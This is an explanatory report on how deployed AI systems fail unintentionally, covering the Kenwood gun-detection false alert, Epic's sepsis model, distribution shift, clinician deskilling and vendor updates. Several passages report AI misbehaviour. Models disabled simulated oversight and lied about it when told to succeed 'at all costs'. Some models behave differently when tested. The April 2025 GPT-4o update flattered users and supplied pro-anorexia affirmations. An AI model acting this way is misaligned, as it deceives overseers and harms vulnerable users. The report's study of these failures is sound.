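# Unintentional safety failures in deployed AI systems: how they arise, how they are detected after purchase, and who is responsible

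## What an unintentional safety breach is, and why tests before sale miss some

A safety breach occurs when an AI system in use causes harm or crosses a safety limit set for it. Some breaches are caused by attackers or by people who misuse the system. Others are unintentional, meaning that the system passed its tests but did damage even though nobody meant any harm. Schools, hospitals, banks and government offices buy many of their AI systems from outside companies, so the people who built a system often have no contact with the people affected by its mistakes.

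On 20 October 2025, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, an AI system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes the system, Gun Detect, which searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the usual process is that when the software rates an image above a set threshold, Omnilert's staff review it and pass it to school security, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. Four teenagers waiting for a lift home after football practice allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. School and police officials had already cancelled the alert. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the armed response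 went ahead because of gaps in how officials communicated and acted on the cancellation. The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, and their account has not been tested in court.

In this case, Omnilert is the vendor, the organisation that supplies the AI system. The school district is the buyer, the organisation that uses a purchased system. EU law calls them the provider and the deployer. The model is the trained program that scores each image. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data and interface, which here include the camera feeds, the alert threshold and the notifications that staff receive. A system can be bad even if its model is good, for instance if the alert threshold is set wrongly.

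An incident is an event in which harm occurred, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. Kenwood would have been a near miss if word of the cancellation had stopped the officers, and probably no one would have recorded it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in circulation and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts "near harm" events, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only harm that happened. The EU AI Act also excludes near misses from its definition of a "serious incident", the category that triggers a legal duty to report. Older high-risk industries collect near misses systematically because they expose hazards before anyone is hurt, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

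An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or submitting forms, as well as producing text. Gun Detect raises an alert and people decide what to do next, which gives them a chance to catch a mistake. An agent may act before anyone has that chance.

### Accident, misuse and attack

A safety breach is unintentional when nobody involved meant to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious use, in which somebody sets out to cause harm with an AI system, from malfunction, in which the system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Attackers can also induce a malfunction. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or a database, and an agent reads them while doing a job for its user and acts on them. This counts as an attack because a third party meant harm, even though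 the user and the developer did not.

A breach can be unintentional even when the user was careless. Inland Fireworks, an Australian firm, asked ChatGPT how to apply for a review after the state safety regulator seized $80,000 worth of its fireworks. The chatbot gave an email address that did not exist. The firm sent its application there a day before the deadline, and the commissioner who heard the matter refused to accept it or allow more time, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an entry in an online list of incidents. The commissioner said the episode showed the risk of relying on a chatbot without checking. The firm was careless, but the breach was still unintentional because neither the firm nor the chatbot's maker wanted the result, and how much the firm is to blame is a separate question.

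Instructions can also be carelessly worded. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. An office worker who typed those words would probably mean "try hard". If a system then disabled its oversight, no definition of malfunction would settle whether it had failed or done as it was told, because that depends on how much common sense the buyer was entitled to expect from it.

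### Who can see a fault, and who can change it

For many AI products, a model developer trains a general-purpose model, an application vendor builds a system around it, a buyer uses the system, and an affected person, such as a patient, job applicant or pupil, bears the consequences. One company may be both developer and vendor.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, internal test results, problems that came up in development | The model itself |
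| Application vendor | The design of the system, its own tests, whatever records buyers share | Instructions, tools, thresholds, interface, choice of model |
| Buyer | The setting, the staff, what people did with each output | Where the system runs, who checks it, whether to switch it off |
| Affected person | The harm, though perhaps not that an AI system played a part | Very little directly; can complain or sue |

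Information is often not shared along this chain. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of what they know about training data and safety problems to themselves, partly for commercial reasons. Developers, in turn, learn how their models behave in a hospital or a school only if somebody there watches and reports back. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the reasons why this often doesn't happen. Some of the reasons are legal. A system's log, the stored record of what it received, produced and did, may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and privacy promises to corporate customers can prevent the company from sharing the rest.

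Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the cases, even though the services had automated monitoring. When harm is spread thinly across many people, the vendor and the buyer may see no sign of it until one of those people complains.

### Five dates

Breaches can be compared using five dates: when the fault began, when it first did harm, when someone able to act on it learned of it (detection), when that person or organisation told the others who needed to know (notification), and when somebody fixed it. The time from the start of the fault to detection is the detection lag, which matters because a software fault repeats, so each day of lag adds another day of failures.

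At Kenwood, officials detected the false alert soon enough to cancel it before the police reached the students. The harm came later the same day, and the students argue that notification failed. They want the court to bar the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or comparable systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. A better model would have prevented the false alert, and a working message to the officers would have prevented the search. Statistics on how accurately the software recognises guns don't measure whether cancellations reach the police.

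The starting date is debatable. If the lag is counted from 2023, when the district introduced software capable of this mistake, it is about two years. Counting from the date of the output is more useful when only one output was wrong. If a fault produces wrong outputs day after day, the lag should be counted from the first, even if nobody recognised it as wrong at the time.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

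Vendors' tests before sale catch many problems, but customers use the systems under conditions that differ from those of the tests. Bengio and colleagues call the result an evaluation gap, meaning that test scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a buyer could not have told them apart by their scores. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, which makes a test that finds no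 problems harder to interpret.

Even under identical conditions, the same input can produce different outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with an "elicitation probability", the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that many queries have an elicitation probability above zero but under 1%. If the probability is 1%, a tester who tries the query once has a 99% chance of seeing an acceptable answer and marking the query as passed. If 100 customers then send the same query, the chance that at least one of them gets the bad answer is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

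Sample size also limits what tests before sale can show. Suppose a vendor runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that the result cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

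After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In a product with 200,000 uses a day, that allows up to about 200 failures a day, or 6,000 if nobody notices for 30 days. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 0.1%. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the vendor would need 600,000 tests without a failure. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test cases came from the same mix as customers' uses and that the testers recognised every failure.

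Baltimore County connected gun detection software to more than 7,000 cameras across 165 schools. If, for illustration, the software checked only one image per camera per minute during a seven-hour school day, it would make about 2.9 million checks daily. An error rate of one in a million would still produce about three false detections a day for people to review.

To get around the limit, Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities on a small test set, took the ten highest, rescaled them so that the tail of the distribution should follow a straight line, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This is an improvement on waiting for a failure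 to occur. The trials concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, though the mathematics applies equally to accidents. Most of them also relied on the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which a buyer of a finished product may never see. Most importantly, the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it compensates for a small sample but not for differences between testing and use.

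*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious adverse outcome. It recommends that governments collect reports of such events from developers and users after release, as they already do for vaccines and aircraft.

### The state of monitoring after sale

A monitor is a person, program or model that checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use. How well does anyone do this? The study by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is an attempt to find out. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, which 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in a NIST consortium attended. The study sorts monitoring into six categories:

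- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system interact, including whether people can understand it.
- **Security:** whether the system withstands attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows the relevant laws and rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** what it does to human welfare more widely.

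Rao and colleagues found agreement that monitoring is necessary but very little agreement on how to do it. They describe best practices, validated methods and even common terms as "nascent". Attendees said they lacked standards to monitor against and high-quality data for judging whether an output was correct. Some did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. These findings come from the organisers' notes on what attendees said and from a literature review that ends in June 2025. The notes are good evidence of what practitioners felt they were missing, but they cannot show how often monitoring fails.

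Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected the subject. The Kenwood students' complaint is largely about what people did with an alert and its cancellation, which a monitor that checks only the software's accuracy would miss.

The study also leaves open who should do the monitoring. Attendees asked this repeatedly, along with who should fix any problems found and how to keep the burden off the end user. Regulations and standards partly answer these questions. Sidhu and colleagues found that they usually place the main responsibility on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy the system. These can be three different organisations, each with a partial view of the product, and the vendor and buyer may each assume that the other is monitoring it.

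## Systems that fail because the buyer's setting differs from the test setting

An AI system can begin to fail without anyone changing it. The vendor measured its accuracy with particular people, equipment and working habits, and the figure applies to a buyer only if the buyer's are similar. Much of the detailed evidence comes from hospitals, which record what happened to each patient, so researchers can compare the outcome with the prediction.

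### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a vendor used to build and test a system and the data the system receives in use. If the difference grows over time, engineers call it drift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard kinds of shift in terms of the inputs *X*, such as a patient's age and blood results, and the outcome *Y* that the model predicts, such as whether the patient has a disease.

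In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a vendor trains a model on younger patients and a buyer uses it on older ones. The training data included few 80-year-olds, so the model's estimates for them may be poor, even though the disease has not changed.

In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common. Two hospitals may see the same disease with the same symptoms but at different rates, and this changes the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a model performs equally well at both hospitals, flagging 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If *p* is the share of patients who are sick, Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged patients who are sick as 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). At a hospital where 10% of patients are sick, this is 47%. Where 2% are sick, it is 14%, so about six alarms in seven are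 false.

In a concept shift, the same inputs come to correspond to a different outcome. This can happen when a new treatment protocol means that patients who would once have deteriorated now recover, or when the definition of a disease changes. For example, doctors used to define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by signs of inflammation, but the current definition, Sepsis-3, uses signs of organ failure. A model that learned the old definition will classify some patients differently from doctors who apply the new one, even when both use the same measurements.

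Butler and colleagues say that several of these changes usually happen together in healthcare, and that statistics alone may not reveal the cause. In their fictional example, a sepsis model works well at one hospital and badly at another. Investigators see that the inputs differ, so they apply a standard correction for covariate shift, giving more weight to the training patients who most resemble those at the second hospital. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. The second hospital might have detected a change with a statistical test, but finding the cause took someone who knew about the equipment.

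Differences between the test equipment and the buyer's equipment have caused problems. Several companies sell software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Duggal and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, invited five companies to try their software on photographs of 250 people in and around Chandigarh, in northern India. An optometrist took the photographs with low-cost cameras that work without drops to widen the pupil. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that one algorithm's sensitivity, the share of cases it detected, was 87% in validation but only 60–80% in these settings. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, was as low as 14%. Mirugwe attributes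 the gap partly to poorer images.

Other software has done well in Indian clinics. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* covers 4,537 eyes photographed with cameras from three manufacturers. It reports that the system, ARDA, referred every patient with severe disease to a specialist. Buyers therefore have to test the particular product with their own cameras.

Language models receive an even wider range of inputs, because users write in their own words. Butler and colleagues note that models trained on Western medical data adapt poorly to local dialects and to how people in poorer countries describe their symptoms. Field studies would measure this effect directly. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to run them.

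### Wrong thresholds, different records and unforeseen uses

Some failures come from the way a buyer sets up the product. Many predictive systems produce a score, and the buyer chooses the threshold at which staff receive an alert. Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the threshold at which the current version would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though both had adjusted the model to their own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even with the software working as designed.

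Hospitals also fill in the same field differently. A vendor may train a model on body mass index measured in a clinic, while the buyer uses the weight patients report. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a related problem, in which local practice affects what staff record and when. For example, if one hospital orders a blood test for everyone and another orders it only for patients who look ill, a missing result is reassuring only at the second hospital.

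Epic warns that its sepsis model's scores from the first hour of care are unreliable until the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan because the patient became septic within the first hour and had no blood count. Almost a third of Michigan's sepsis patients therefore had no reliable score before they became septic.

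A buyer may also use a product in a way the vendor did not foresee. Hospital patients are usually sicker than those who visit a family doctor, and many are there because a doctor referred them, so a model built on hospital admissions may misjudge risk in a family practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that machine learning systems can be poor at recognising a change of context and may keep making wrong predictions with confidence.

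### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk score. It updated each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high so that they could begin treatment early.

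In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later reported alert counts from four health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

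The model was the same, but its inputs had shifted because the patients were different. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The increase in alerts therefore does not show that the model had become less accurate, though staff still had to deal with the extra alerts during a pandemic.

The model's low accuracy at Michigan took longer to discover. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

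*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by Wong, Otles and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021, reported a very different figure, an AUC of 0.63. They compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

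With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model was most useful when it flagged a patient with sepsis whom staff had not given antibiotics in time, which happened in 183 stays. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find each such patient.

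Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. Epic said the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also argued that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, and that finding such patients was the model's purpose.

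A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

Part of the disagreement came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Epic's and Michigan's figures therefore measure how well the model predicts two different things, and Epic's is based on what hospitals billed for, although buyers wanted to know about sick patients.

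The model's measured accuracy also depended on when its scores were taken. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Another Michigan team tested the effect on 77,000 patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62%, close to the 2021 result, when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, little better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seemed to be relying on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, so it looked most accurate for patients whose doctors had less need of a warning.

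Not every hospital got the same results as Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Outside evaluations of the first version have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so some hospitals got roughly the performance Epic had promised.

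More than two years passed between the release and the published validation. The COVID-19 alerts led to action within weeks, probably because too many alerts interrupt people's work, whereas a missed case produces no alert to complain about. The date of the first harm is unknown because the validation compared scores with diagnoses and did not trace injuries to the model's mistakes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. It also uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic said it had chosen with doctors from leading healthcare organisations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

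Three studies published in 2026 tested the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, examined 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. Each study calculated the AUC in two ways. The first compares a patient's highest score with whether that patient developed sepsis. The second compares scores throughout the stay with whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

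| Study | Trained on local patients? | AUC per patient stay | AUC per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (within 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the old and new versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at all four health systems. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. False alarms remain common, though. At the threshold that catches 60% of cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

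The low AUC at Tufts may be due to the lack of local training. The method may also have contributed, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Whatever the cause, there were about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first, to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues tried this on the Tufts data, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance (0.5). They think early false alarms silenced the later alerts that would have come just before patients became septic.

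The definition of sepsis also affects the results. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same scores for the same patients and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A buyer who sees only one of these numbers needs to know which definition it is based on.

### How human checking weakens

As with Gun Detect, people decide whether to act on a sepsis alert. Some buyers' staff will catch more of the model's mistakes than others, and using the system can change how staff behave.

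*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, describes automation bias as the tendency to defer to a system even when one's own judgement would have been right. This bias can affect people before the system produces any output. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors became worse at finding cancer on breast X-rays when they expected help from AI.

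Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, as people stop responding because so many alerts are false. With 24 false alerts for each correct one, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 96% of the time. Mirugwe cites a study in which staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and notes that the low rate reflects workload as well as the model's failings.

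Better design may help. The engineers who built TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, consulted nurses and intensive care doctors throughout. Mirugwe reports that sepsis deaths fell in a study at several hospitals that used it. TREWS also differs from Epic's model in its training data and hospital support, so the consultation may not explain the whole difference in results.

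The third way checking can weaken is through loss of skill. People may become worse at tasks that software does for them, which makes them less able to notice its mistakes or manage when it is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

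Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

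Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the software was on, more than the 22.4% on days when it was off but less than the 28.4% before they had any software. In earlier randomised trials, detection was higher with AI than without it. If doctors in those trials had also become worse at working unaided, that comparison would have exaggerated the benefit of AI.

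The study cannot show that AI caused the decline. It compares two periods at the same centres, without a group of centres that never adopted the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that this increase in workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The mix of patients may also have changed, because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists.

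There are other reasons for caution. The decline was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent examining each bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors were rushing. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI, a problem that better training in finding adenomas might not fix.

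If the effect is real, a buyer could easily miss it. A hospital that monitored only the software's performance would learn nothing about the days when it was off, and comparing "on" days with "off" days would make the software look helpful. The Polish researchers found the decline because they had detection rates from before the software arrived. They collected their data between April and October 2022 and published the result more than three and a half years after the centres began using the software.

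## Failures that arrive with the vendor's updates

Hospitals could choose when to move to the second version of Epic's sepsis model, but buyers of a hosted system, which runs on the vendor's computers and is used over the internet, often can't choose when to update. The vendor can change the product overnight, and it may then behave differently even though the buyer's patients, equipment and staff are the same as before.

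### What can change behind the same name

A vendor can replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of launching it in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI was running two models called GPT-5.6 Sol, a new one in ChatGPT and the July version in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the release, labels them by month.

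The vendor can also change parts of the system other than the model. It may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message) or adjust a filter (a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers). If a vendor made its filter for sexual content stricter, a sexual health clinic's system could stop answering patients' questions. Faults in the hardware and software that run the model can also spoil its answers.

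Sometimes a request reaches a different model from the one the customer selected. In August 2026 paying ChatGPT users reported on OpenAI's forum that they had selected GPT-5.6 and received answers from the weaker GPT-5.5-mini, with no notice of the switch. One of them, in the thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, found the evidence in technical data from OpenAI's server on 23 August and saw normal service return on 26 August. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a user complained that the label on the answers still named GPT-5.6 Sol. The closing reply there, apparently from OpenAI staff, mentioned a remedy but added that the company may limit access to some models because of account activity, so some of the switching may have been deliberate.

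### Why an average improvement can break one buyer's use

Suppose the old version of a system answers 850 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new version answers 900. The update could have fixed 80 answers and broken 30. If all 30 involve converting drug doses, a pharmacy that uses the system only for that now has a much worse product, even though the vendor's overall figure is accurate.

The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, and it scored 54.0 on a test of clinicians' tasks, up from 38.4. It did about as well as the older model on most of OpenAI's safety tests, but worse on gore and sexual content. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's safety policies tripled, from 3.3% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant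 to 9.9%. A counselling service would need to run its own tests before using this update, though a law firm would probably welcome it.

OpenAI released the model. It noted that trials with real users had not shown an increase in bad replies and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the 9.9% does not apply to ordinary conversations. But a trial with real users can easily miss a problem that arises in only a few conversations.

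In 2023, researchers disagreed about how to measure changes between versions of a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. The paper initially reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that every number in the test was prime. They argued that the March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime" whatever the number, so the test had detected a change in the model's usual answer and no loss of mathematical ability.

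The paper also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop occurred because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the researchers counted as an error. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the drop is weak evidence about the model's ability to program. But the change would still have broken a product that ran the model's code automatically, so buyers need to test for changes in behaviour as well as ability.

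### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by the next day all ChatGPT users had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

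An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.77 against 0.63. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 against 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though each signal still scores both answers as it did before.

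The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thought the combination might have caused the failure.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received the new version liked it, but this was weak evidence of safety, since people tend to like flattery and the training had already rewarded the model for pleasing them.

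Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Users soon complained about the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. It supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". This was a near miss, because the person was pretending. Nobody has established whether or when the update first harmed someone.

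By Sunday 27 April, about three days after releasing the update, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

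### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

The GPT-4o update reached everyone and noticeably changed the model's manner. Later that year, Anthropic had a harder problem to diagnose when three faults overlapped in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them.

| Fault | Began in 2025 | Models | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, reaching the last platform on 18 September |
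| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Software lost the likeliest next words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unexpectedly misdirected many more requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

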